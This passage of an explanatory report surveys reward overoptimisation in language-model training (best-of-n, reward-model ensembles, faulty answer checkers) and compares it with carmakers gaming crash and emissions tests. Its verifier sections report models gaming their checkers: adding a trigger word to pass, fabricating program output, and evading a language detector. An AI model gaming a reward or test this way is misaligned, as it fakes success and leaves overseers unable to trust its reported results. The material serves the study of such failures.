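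A developer can also keep n fixed and select less strictly by score. Soft best-of-n picks one of the n answers at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score), so λ = 0 ignores the scores and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 answers to one prompt, with a metric they made misleading for the top 5% of scores. From about 50 draws, soft selection with the best λ achieved about 10% more of the goal than ordinary best-of-n. When they used trained reward models that conflicted with the goal at every level of optimisation, the best λ was zero.

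Best-of-n selection may rarely harm the goal at moderate n. Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each problem in two sets of mathematics problems and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, none of the curves of accuracy against n had a statistically supported fall. One reward model failed on the harder problems when it saw the answers without the questions. Its best n dropped from 64 to 4, and by n = 256 the share of correct answers was 6 percentage points below the peak. These results can't be extrapolated beyond 256 draws, because a flaw in the top 0.01% of scores has almost no effect until n reaches the thousands.

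The sample has to let you compare answers to the same prompt. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites an audit by Landesberg of best-of-4 selection on 5,000 prompts. The overall correlation between scores and labels greatly overstated how well the scores picked the best of four answers. Much of that correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

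### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

A developer without many gold scores can try to estimate where the reward model is likely to be wrong. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), the most common method is to train several reward models with different random seeds, sometimes on different samples of the data, and see how much their scores vary. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine the scores: taking the mean, using the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

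Suppose three reward models score one answer 6, 6 and 6 and another 9, 8 and 3. The second answer has the higher mean, 6.7 to 6. The first wins if answers are ranked by their lowest score, 6 to 3, or by the mean minus half the variance, 6 to 3.2. The last two rules are pessimistic. They avoid answers that only some of the models overrate, but they also reject good answers that are unusual enough for the models to score them very differently.

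Averaging helps only with errors that the models don't share. If each of J models has an error variance of s² and the errors have an average correlation of ρ, the error of the mean score has a variance of

s² [ 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J ].

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance by 40% and a hundred reduce it by 49.5%, which is still slightly less than two independent models would. Afrin and Shihab report that in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles worked better when their members differed before reward-model training. Even then, every member shared some failures.

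Reducing the error variance by averaging reward models can still be valuable. Afrin and Shihab prove that if errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the answer chosen by best-of-n is on average at most 2√(2v log n) worse than the best answer drawn, where v is the variance of the combined error. The bound holds even if the error depends on quality. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model's error is normally distributed with a variance of 0.067, the bound guarantees an average gain of at least 0.94 over a single random draw when n = 100. Averaging five such models whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5 raises the guaranteed gain to 1.29.

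Disagreement between the models can't reveal the errors they share. If all of them overrate long answers by two points, that error creates no disagreement, and their scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were two points better. Afrin and Shihab also cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, which found that estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to actual error and that choosing new training examples by disagreement did no better than choosing at random.

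Detecting shared errors therefore requires a measurement from outside the ensemble. A single outside judge isn't enough to measure them precisely, because the judge's mistakes look like an error shared by all the models. Afrin and Shihab use two outside judges whose errors are independent, such as an automatic checker and a separate model. They compute every reward model's error once against each judge and take the covariance between the two sets of results, which cancels the judges' errors.

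Researchers have also made best-of-n more cautious. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that ordinary best-of-n is already optimal for win rate if n is well chosen. It proposes a version that stays closer to the base model and has a guarantee that doesn't get worse as n grows. This version resembles a chi-squared penalty, and its main benefit is that a poor choice of n does less harm. No form of selection can do better than a perfect scorer, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that when goal values are normally distributed, a perfect scorer gains at most √(2 log n) standard deviations.

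### Signs of trouble during training

To detect overoptimisation during training, a developer has to collect fresh human or gold judgements at intervals. For example, people could compare the current model's answers with those from an earlier checkpoint. With 400 comparisons, the current model's win rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a win rate below 45% would be good evidence that the model has got worse.

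Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, recorded both the metric and the goal while training an 8-billion-parameter model on yes/no legal questions. Their metric was not a learned reward model but a formula that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. The goal fell almost immediately:

| Training step | Metric | Accuracy on 84 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
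| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

By the end of training, after 476 steps, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen from 50% to 7%, mainly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer had fallen from 90% to 11%. The prompt asked for the yes or no at the end, and the metric rewarded responses longer than the 256-token limit, so most responses were cut off before the answer. This was a single training run, and allowing longer responses might have restored many of the answers.

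Sahoo and Shenk also tracked the correlation between metric and goal over a moving window. They expected it to start near 1 in a healthy run and drift towards zero as the metric stopped working. In their run it stayed close to zero throughout and ended at −0.02, so there was no fall to warn them. However, the low starting value was a warning that even a little optimisation might not help.

The correlation also did not reflect the collapse because the goal was scored as 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a missing one. A model that guesses and a model that never answers both average about zero on this measure, so the average score on the 320 questions fell only from 0.10 to 0.03 while accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. A developer who wants to detect missing answers needs a measure of the goal that counts them as failures.

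Under reweighting, the goal keeps rising as long as its covariance with the metric is positive, even if the correlation between them is falling. A developer should therefore watch for the correlation to turn negative, which is hard to detect in a small sample. With 128 answers, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.09, so a weak positive relation is hard to tell from a weak negative one.

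Developers can also use fresh human judgements to train a new reward model and continue from there. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that a and b stay the same in each round and that the distances x add up. Reaching a total distance x in k equal rounds then gives a gold score of

x(a − b log x + b log k),

which is higher than the score from a single round by bx log k. This implies that k rounds, each stopped at its peak, bring k times the gain of one. That can't continue indefinitely if answers have a limited quality, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became too short.

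## Deciding which errors in a reward to fix

A developer who compares a reward with fresh human judgements will usually find more errors than there is time to fix. The largest errors are not necessarily the ones to fix first, because size is a poor guide to harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that an error shared by every output is harmless, however large it is. A much smaller error on a common output can ruin a model.

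### How a reward changes the model's probabilities

Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which sample outputs, score them and make the high-scoring ones more likely. In the simplest model of this, each output has a number called a logit, and its probability is proportional to exp(logit). Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, derive how fast the logit of an output y changes:

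π(y) A(y) ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) A(z) ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩, summing over all other outputs z.

Here π(y) is the output's current probability, and A(y) is its advantage, which is its score minus the model's current average score. The features φ(y) are the numbers that represent the output inside the model, and ‖φ(y)‖² is their squared length. The sum adds the effect of other outputs. Rewarding another output z makes y more likely if their features are similar, because the inner product ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ is then positive, and less likely if their features point in opposing directions.

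When the features of different outputs are orthogonal and have length one, policy gradient changes each output's logit in proportion to π(y) A(y). The logit of a common output with a small advantage can therefore rise faster than that of a rare output with a large one. Reweighting by exp(βM) instead changes each logit in proportion to the score alone.

### Harmless, helpful and harmful errors

Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt, with the true rewards from Shang and colleagues' illustration. The last two rows show what happens if the mediocre answer wrongly gets a reward of −1.

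| | Best | Mediocre | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 2% | 78% | 20% |
| True reward | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Advantage, accurate scores | 0.56 | 0.36 | −1.44 |
| Change in logit, accurate scores | 0.011 | 0.278 | −0.289 |
| Advantage, mediocre answer scored −1 | 1.96 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Change in logit, mediocre answer scored −1 | 0.039 | −0.031 | −0.008 |

With accurate scores, the mediocre answer's logit rises 25 times as fast as the best answer's. The best answer's probability falls to about 0.2% before it recovers, and it takes roughly 3,000 units of training time to reach 90%. With the mistaken score, it reaches 90% in about 22 units. The error helps because training no longer stalls at the mediocre answer. Shang and colleagues proved that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

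Whether the error helps also depends on when training stops. After 10 units, the average true reward is about 0.75 with accurate scores and below 0.4 with the mistaken score. The mistaken score leads to a higher true reward only after about 20 units, so a developer with a small training budget would be better off with the accurate scores.

Now suppose the common answer is really worth −1 and the reward wrongly gives it 0.8. This error is the same size and affects the same answer, but it is harmful. The best answer still has the highest score, so training eventually reaches it, but takes roughly 3,000 units instead of 22. If the common answer scored higher than the best one, training could settle on the common answer permanently.

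Shang and colleagues describe two kinds of harmless error, one of which is a wrong score that is still below the model's average when training starts. For example, if a bad answer scored −0.5 instead of −1, training would still make it less likely. But scoring an output too low is harmful if that output is the best one.

The other kind is a wrong score on an output that the model almost never produces. Its tiny π(y) makes its effect on training tiny too. The longer the training, the rarer the output must be. Suppose scores can be wrong by up to 2 points, and we want the errors to change the trained model's probabilities by at most one percentage point. The paper's theorem guarantees this if the affected outputs start with a combined probability below about one in 2 million for one unit of training, or one in 50 billion for two units. The bound is very cautious, but a rare output with too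 high a score can become common if training continues long enough.

Similarity between outputs can change which of these categories an error belongs to. If the best and mediocre answers have very similar features, rewarding the mediocre one may be necessary to reach the best one. If their features oppose each other, the delay gets longer and training may never reach the best answer.

The theory simplifies language model training in three ways. It uses a linear softmax policy, whose features stay fixed during training, whereas a real language model's features change. It assumes exact gradients, which account for every possible output, whereas real training estimates them from a small sample of outputs. It also covers only a single prompt, so it leaves out how training on one prompt affects the answers to others.

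### Counting only the ranking errors that matter

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, which is how often it scores the answer people preferred above the alternatives. Shang and colleagues adjusted this measure to ignore some harmless errors. Their harm-aware accuracy does not penalise a wrong ranking if every rejected answer scores below the language model's average score for that prompt. For example, if the preferred answer scores 2, the rejected one scores 3 and the average is 5, training will probably make neither answer more likely. Another version gives more weight to answers that the language model is likely to produce.

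They tested the measures on four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained each with 13 reward models on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and used a separate reward model as the goal. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in the goal better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually led to less regret. Weighting by probability didn't consistently help.

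Even so, the rank correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 for every version of the measure and was sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, such a correlation has a standard error of about 0.29, so the results for any one language model are weak evidence. Accuracy was also a much worse predictor of improvement when the researchers measured it on a standard benchmark instead of the training prompts. A developer could use harm-aware accuracy to shortlist reward models, but would still need short training runs to choose between them.

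### When partial credit slows learning

The same theory applies to partial credit. If a task has two requirements and the model often meets one but rarely both, answers that meet only one are common but mediocre. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two added requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each requirement, and the other gave a point only for meeting both.

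When one requirement was much easier than the other at the start, a model trained with partial credit could end up learning only the easy one, while a model trained with the all-or-nothing reward could learn both. When the requirements were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well.

In some exceptions, partial credit taught both requirements quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed. An all-or-nothing reward works only if there are some successes to reinforce. If one answer in a thousand is fully correct and the developer samples eight per prompt, 99.2% of prompts produce no success. Shang and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues in which starting with partial credit and then switching to full correctness did better than requiring full correctness throughout. A developer can choose between partial credit and an all-or-nothing reward by measuring how often the untrained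 model already gets everything right.

### What automatic checkers get wrong

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic checker that compares the final answer with a key or runs the program on tests. Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one checker's wrong rejections, and that adding a full stop could turn a pass into a fail. Another checker allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000.

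Tests for programs more often accept wrong solutions, because they cover only some cases. Gupta and Joshi report that a program searching for such gaps found a fix that was known to be incorrect but passed the tests in 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

Tests written by language models can also reject correct solutions. In *Veritas* (2026), model-written checkers for 33 computer tasks accepted the official solution 30% to 52% of the time, with missing verdicts counted as errors. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) found that 49% of the programs that failed machine-written tests passed tests written by junior human experts.

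### Why random errors mostly slow training

Suppose a checker makes random mistakes, accepting each wrong output with probability FP and rejecting each correct output with probability FN. These mistakes multiply both the gap between the average scores of correct and wrong outputs and every output's advantage by 1 − FP − FN. With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, the factor is 0.7. Training moves in the same direction as it would with a perfect checker, but more slowly.

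*Rate or Fate?* tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with deliberately corrupted verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| False positives | False negatives | Factor | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
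| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

All the runs had the same length, so they don't show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up.

Models from different families tolerate different amounts of reward noise. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

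The effect of errors also depends on whether they affect whole groups of answers or individual ones. Many developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on simple Python problems. Reversing every verdict in 20% of groups lowered the average score by less than one point from 89.0%, although the confidence interval includes a loss of nearly three points. Reversing 10% of verdicts individually lowered the peak score by about four points. The paper used only two runs for each type of error.

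Reversing every verdict in a group changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times its normal value, so when p is below 1/2, most groups still move the model in the right direction. Individual errors instead distort the comparisons within a group.

Real errors are rarely independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) questions the assumption that they are, using 24,998 groups of eight real answers. Answers to the same question often share a format, so a checker that rejects one correct answer may reject the others too. Developers therefore can't use the experiments with random errors to determine what error rate is safe for a real checker.

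### Errors that the model learns to trigger

A systematic false positive can become more common during training because the model can learn to produce whatever triggers it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on decimal arithmetic with a checker that also passed any answer containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

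With "Certainly", the model added the word to working that was mostly sound. Once nearly every answer passed, all the advantages were close to zero, so there was nothing left to learn from. With "python", the model wrote code and then made up its output, so the checker was rewarding a habit that produced wrong answers.

How often the model used the trigger before training, and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average, largely predicted the outcome. Common triggers caused collapse if they went with worse answers and a plateau if they went with better ones. Rare triggers that went with worse answers usually faded away. The direction of the errors also mattered. A checker that accepted answers slightly too high or too low did less damage than one that accepted errors in only one direction, even though the second made fewer mistakes at the start.

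Systematic false negatives usually did less harm because the model could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words. Both then improved at arithmetic. A model can't avoid the errors like this if the checker rejects every correct answer to some kind of question.

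Some false positives do little damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of incomplete program tests in which false positives inflated the training score by 8.4 points but hardly affected accuracy on new problems. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, performance on real tests peaked at 70% with a 4-billion-parameter judge, then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. The peak was 87% with a 30-billion-parameter judge. They did only one run with each judge.

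### Can a model learn from random rewards?

Shao and colleagues (2025) reported that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or the answer key was wrong. With a wrong key, the model came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked that key and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed these, the model trained on wrong answers scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

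The wrong answers came from the model itself, so it was likely to produce them, and the reward scored them too highly. During training, the model earned more than twice as much reward from them as from correct answers. Zhu and Kang also tested ordinary human mistakes, using 600 database questions, 62% of which needed correction. Across five models, accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the uncorrected questions than after training on the corrected ones.

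Truly random rewards, by contrast, have no relation to any output, so every output's average advantage is zero and the equation predicts no consistent change. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much one update can change the model, can still make the model more confident in answers it already favours. But the paper also finds that greater confidence alone isn't enough to improve accuracy.

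One explanation of the gains is memorisation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had already seen many of the test problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave consistent gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of memorisation in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo. It also found a small gain on a cleaner test, which came from the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. The paper attributes this gain to abilities the model already had, such as setting out a solution in a standard way.

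Memory and existing abilities could both contribute to the gains from random rewards, and the evidence supports these explanations more than it supports the idea that random rewards teach new mathematics. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that a model can get better at returning an answer without getting better at solving new problems. A developer testing a new reward should therefore compare it with a random one, on new problems and with models from more than one family. If both produce the same gain, the gain isn't evidence that the new reward measures anything useful.

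### What to repair first

The most urgent errors to fix are those that overscore likely outputs. If an output has probability π and its score is e points too high, the error adds π(1 − π)e to the growth of its logit. A half-point error on a type of answer the model gives 10% of the time therefore has over 20 times the effect of a two-point error on a type it gives 0.1% of the time. To find these errors, a developer can sample a few hundred outputs from the current model, group them by format, style and method, and check the most common high-scoring groups by hand.

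Overscored outputs that are still rare are the next priority. They may become common as the model changes, so the developer should repeat the check during training. They are more urgent if the developer also plans to use best-of-n with a large n, which can select a rare output even if it appears only once among the samples.

Correct outputs that score too low can usually wait, unless the checker rejects every correct answer to some kind of question. Still, fixing their scores raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5% in one study cited by Gupta and Joshi. Some fixes, such as ignoring a final full stop, are easy enough to make immediately. Mediocre outputs that score too low come last, because correcting their scores could make training stall.

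If the reward overscores a common output and the error is too hard to fix, the developer can use a more accurate and expensive checker for some of the training steps. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using a perfect checker for one step in ten was mostly enough to prevent a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it for one step in two.

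## What happened when makers designed products to pass a test

Car makers have spent decades designing vehicles to do well in crash tests and fuel-consumption tests, and researchers have measured how the same vehicles perform on the road. Drivers of cars with better crash ratings die less often. Official carbon dioxide (CO2) figures improved too, but more than half of the improvement between 2009 and 2020 did not occur in actual driving.

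### Crash ratings and deaths

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, crash-tests cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In its original side test, a 1,500-kilogram barrier shaped like the front of an SUV hits the driver's side at 50 km/h. The rating depends on how far the side caves in and on the forces on two dummies. The share of tested vehicles rated good rose from 17% in 2003, the test's first year, to 100% in 2010.

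Teoh and Lund, in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, compared these ratings with deaths from 2000 to 2009. They included only models with head and torso side airbags as standard, so their results show what a better rating adds beyond airbags. They divided the number of drivers killed by the estimated number involved in police-reported driver's-side crashes. The last column adjusts for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight.

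| Rating for driver protection | Drivers killed | Drivers in such crashes | Deaths per 100,000 | Adjusted risk compared with poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 150 | 163,657 | 92 | 70% lower |
| Acceptable | 44 | 32,390 | 136 | 64% lower |
| Marginal | 99 | 52,072 | 190 | 49% lower |
| Poor | 64 | 18,433 | 347 | – |

The unadjusted death rate was already 73% lower for good-rated cars than for poor-rated ones, so the adjustment hardly changed the result. But the adjustment can't fully account for careful people buying safer cars. Counting deaths per crash removes differences in how often people crash, but differences in how severe their crashes are remain.

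Good-rated cars also did better in crashes that the side test doesn't imitate. Per registered vehicle, occupants on the struck side died 68% less often in good-rated cars than in poor-rated ones, and deaths in all other kinds of crash were 57% lower. Teoh and Lund, who both worked for IIHS, think that a strong passenger compartment helps in many kinds of crash. Careful drivers or better crash-avoidance technology could also produce this pattern. If these factors explained the entire 57%, side protection itself would have cut struck-side deaths by only about 26%.

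European studies mostly find that better ratings go with fewer severe injuries. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, studied pairs of cars that had hit each other. Cars with three or four stars from Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, were about 30% safer when measured by severe and fatal injuries, but no safer when measured by minor ones. *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results* found that the risk of fatal injury was 40% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, plus or minus 16 percentage points.

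However, *Real-world performance of vehicle crash test* (Segui-Gomez, Lopez-Valdes and Frampton) found no statistically significant benefit in 1,259 British cases that closely resembled the tests. A sample of that size contains few deaths, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. But comparisons between star ratings can overstate the benefit, because five-star cars are mostly newer designs. *Developments in car crash safety since the 1980s* (2020) found steady improvement in Swedish crash data over several decades, but some of that improvement would probably have happened without ratings.

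Once nearly every car has the top rating, the rating no longer helps buyers choose between cars, but the measurements behind it still can. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* reports that a driver's risk of death was 30% lower for each 10-centimetre reduction in how far the pillar between the doors moved inwards in the test. Most of the other measurements also predicted deaths, even though at least 75% of vehicles were already within the good range on them. IIHS has since introduced a harder side test, and its *Most midsize SUVs perform well in new side test* reports that only one of the first 20 small SUVs earned a good rating.

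### New tests and untested seats

The first IIHS crash test, which began in 1995, drives 40% of a car's width into a barrier at 40 mph. By 2012 virtually every car did well, but people were still dying in frontal crashes. About a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of good-rated cars involved only the front corner, outside the main structure that absorbs the impact. IIHS therefore added a "small overlap" test that uses 25% of the width. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), about 10% of cars earned a good rating at first, and virtually all do now.

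*IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) found that, after similar adjustments, drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated cars. The figure covers all frontal crashes because the federal data don't identify small overlap ones. If a quarter of the deaths occurred in small overlap crashes and the new designs helped only there, a 12% reduction in deaths overall would mean a 48% reduction in deaths from those crashes.

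The test at first covered only the driver's side, and some makers strengthened only that side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes passenger-side tests of seven small SUVs, all with good driver-side ratings. On the passenger side, one performed at a good level, three at acceptable, two at marginal and one at poor. The poor one, a Toyota RAV4, caved in up to 13 inches more than on the driver's side. Two other models looked symmetrical under the bumper covers but were also much weaker on the passenger side.

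Comparing two sides of the same car avoids the usual problem of separating the effect of a car's design from the effect of who buys it, because both sides have the same buyer, maker and model year. Small differences can come from chance or from the pedals and steering, which brace the driver's side, but those don't explain a 13-inch difference. The RAV4 also did well on the passenger side in the older 40% test. This didn't surprise IIHS engineers, because makers sell many models in countries that drive on the left, where testers run that test on the other side.

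The results don't show that the small overlap test made passengers less safe than before. IIHS had encouraged makers to strengthen the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. It introduced a passenger-side test in 2017, and Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* reports that, from the 2018 model year, cars needed a good or acceptable result in it to win the top IIHS award. By 2023 virtually every car tested earned a good rating on both sides.

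Rear seats fell behind in a similar way. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022) reports on 15 small SUVs that all had good ratings in the original frontal test. When IIHS put a second dummy in the back, only two earned a good rating and nine were poor. In cars from model year 2007 onwards, belted passengers in the back have a 46% higher risk of fatal injury than people in the front, although the back used to be safer. Most of this reversal may come from better airbags and belts in the front. Stiffer cars may also stop more abruptly, which would be harder on passengers with basic belts, but comparing the front and back seats can't show whether this contributed.

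### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

The European Union limits the average CO2 emissions of each maker's new cars, as measured in a laboratory test. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) compares those official values with two records of fuel use on the road. One comes from a German website where drivers log their fuel and mileage. The other comes from meters that the EU has required in new cars since 2021, with usable data from 7.8 million vehicles. The gap is the percentage by which road emissions exceed the official value. The table excludes plug-in hybrids.

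| Year of registration | Laboratory test | Road data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | old | drivers' logs | 4% |
| 2016 | old | drivers' logs | 37% |
| 2018 | old | drivers' logs | 30% |
| 2018 | new | drivers' logs | 8% |
| 2023 | new | drivers' logs | 12% |
| 2023 | new | on-board meters | 19% |

The drivers' logs probably understate the gap, because they mostly cover private cars, and company cars tend to have larger gaps. The European Commission's first analysis, described in CarExpert's *The green tech that's more than three times dirtier*, found gaps of 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesels registered in 2021.

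Some of the improvement was real. Between 2009 and 2020, average official emissions fell by 26% and road emissions by 12%. From 2018 to 2023, official emissions fell by 28% and road emissions by 15%, but the fall in road emissions came almost entirely from electric cars, which emit no exhaust CO2 in the laboratory or on the road. Without them, official emissions fell by 16% and road emissions by 1%.

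The gap shrank from 30% to 8% for cars of the same year when only the official test changed. Changes in traffic or driving habits could have widened the gap, but they wouldn't explain this drop. The old test let makers decide much about how the car was prepared, such as which tyres it used. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, documented a sharp rise in such gaming. In an earlier summary of the work, they estimated that a policy like the EU's roughly triples what a single firm gains by gaming when all its competitors are honest.

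Buyers may also gain from gaming, even when it fools them. Misleading figures lead some people to choose the wrong car, but gaming costs less than fuel-saving technology, and competition leads carmakers to pass on some of the saving in lower prices. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, the price effect was about ten times as large as the harm from poor choices over a wide range of assumptions. Dissatisfied customers are therefore unlikely to stop gaming. But lower prices do nothing to cut emissions, which was the policy's goal.

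Makers can also have a reason to make a score look worse. The EU planned to set its 2025 targets relative to results from the new test. *Ending the cheating and collusion*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, accused makers of planning to inflate those results beforehand, and calculated that an extra 10 g/km would wipe out more than half of the planned fuel savings. If makers did this, the 8% gap in 2018 was artificially small, and some of its later growth occurred only because they stopped inflating the results.

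### Plug-in hybrids

Plug-in hybrids have a much larger gap because their official value depends on an assumption about how people use them. If u is the assumed share of driving that uses the battery,

official CO2 = u × (CO2 using the battery) + (1 − u) × (CO2 using the engine).

Suppose a car emits nothing on battery power and 150 g/km with the engine. If the official formula assumes that the battery covers 80% of driving, the official value is 30 g/km. If the battery actually covers only 30%, the car emits 105 g/km on average. The assumed share rises with the car's electric range, so a maker can lower the official value by fitting a larger battery, even if owners rarely charge it.

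Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 265% more CO2 than their official values. Those registered in 2023 emitted 401% more, or about five times the official value. The excess averaged 99 g/km over the three years. newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026) quotes an estimate of 20 million tonnes of uncounted CO2 a year. This is the lifetime total for each year's new cars, since the estimate is based on 840,000 new cars a year and 240,000 kilometres per car.

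For plug-in hybrids, the metric and the goal have recently moved in opposite directions. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports Transport & Environment figures showing that average official emissions of new plug-in hybrids fell from 28 g/km in 2023 to 24 g/km in 2024, while their road emissions rose from 138 to 145 g/km. Changes in which models people bought may explain part of this. The Irish Examiner's *Plug-in hybrids pollute almost as much as petrol cars, report finds* covers an earlier analysis by the same group, in which plug-in hybrids still emitted less than ordinary cars, but only 19% less on the road, compared with 75% less in the laboratory.

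The problem persisted after the on-board meters revealed it, because their readings don't yet count towards makers' targets. The Commission is due to propose a way of adjusting each maker's results from 2030. The EU also scheduled two corrections to the assumed battery share, in 2025 and 2027, and carmakers want it to cancel the second.

### Software that recognised the test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that detected when a car was undergoing an official emissions test. It used signals such as speed, air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves in a laboratory. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen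 admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

Researchers found the fraud by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed it, however accurate they were.

In 2017 the EU began to require a road test of this kind for new models, and in 2019 it extended the requirement to all new cars. The laboratory limit for diesels stayed at 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Roadside measurements have since shown that diesels approved under the new rules emit far less in traffic than earlier ones built to the same limit. The scandal also brought prosecutions and close public attention, so the road test may not explain all of the improvement. But the road test sets no limit for CO2, and the CO2 gap grew over the same years.

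### Why the results differed

Four features of the tests help to explain the contrast, and anyone can check them before relying on a similar test.

| | Crash ratings | Official CO2 values | Diesel nitrogen oxides before road tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the score without the goal | hard for the tested part of the car | cheap, through test preparation or assumed battery use | cheap, through software |
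| Conditions covered | a few crash types, but a strong compartment helps in others | a fixed laboratory cycle | a fixed laboratory cycle |
| Recognising the test | little use, as the body is equally strong in every crash | possible | Volkswagen did it |
| Independent measurement of the goal | national records of deaths throughout | drivers' logs, then meters from 2021 | rare until about 2014 |

Crash testers also added new tests when nearly every car passed the old ones, while the EU kept its old fuel test until 2017. In a 2017 press release, reproduced in Brave New Europe's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, Uwe Tietge points out that the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption grew much less in the US, and credits independent checks of cars already on the road. The comparison is only partial because American rules, cars and driving differ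 in other ways too.

Two industry cases can't show how much each favourable feature matters, because the features mostly occur together. The crash tests also had the advantage that car makers already had a commercial reason to protect occupants, since drivers want to survive a crash, whereas most of the harm from exhaust gases falls on other people. The weak passenger sides of 2016 suggest this reason was not enough by itself.

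## Setting compliance metrics for AI products

Companies that sell AI products increasingly have to pass tests or publish measurements. Most of these rules let the company choose the measure, the test cases or the pass mark, so a metric can satisfy the law and still be a poor guide to whether the product is safe or fair.

### What the rules make companies measure

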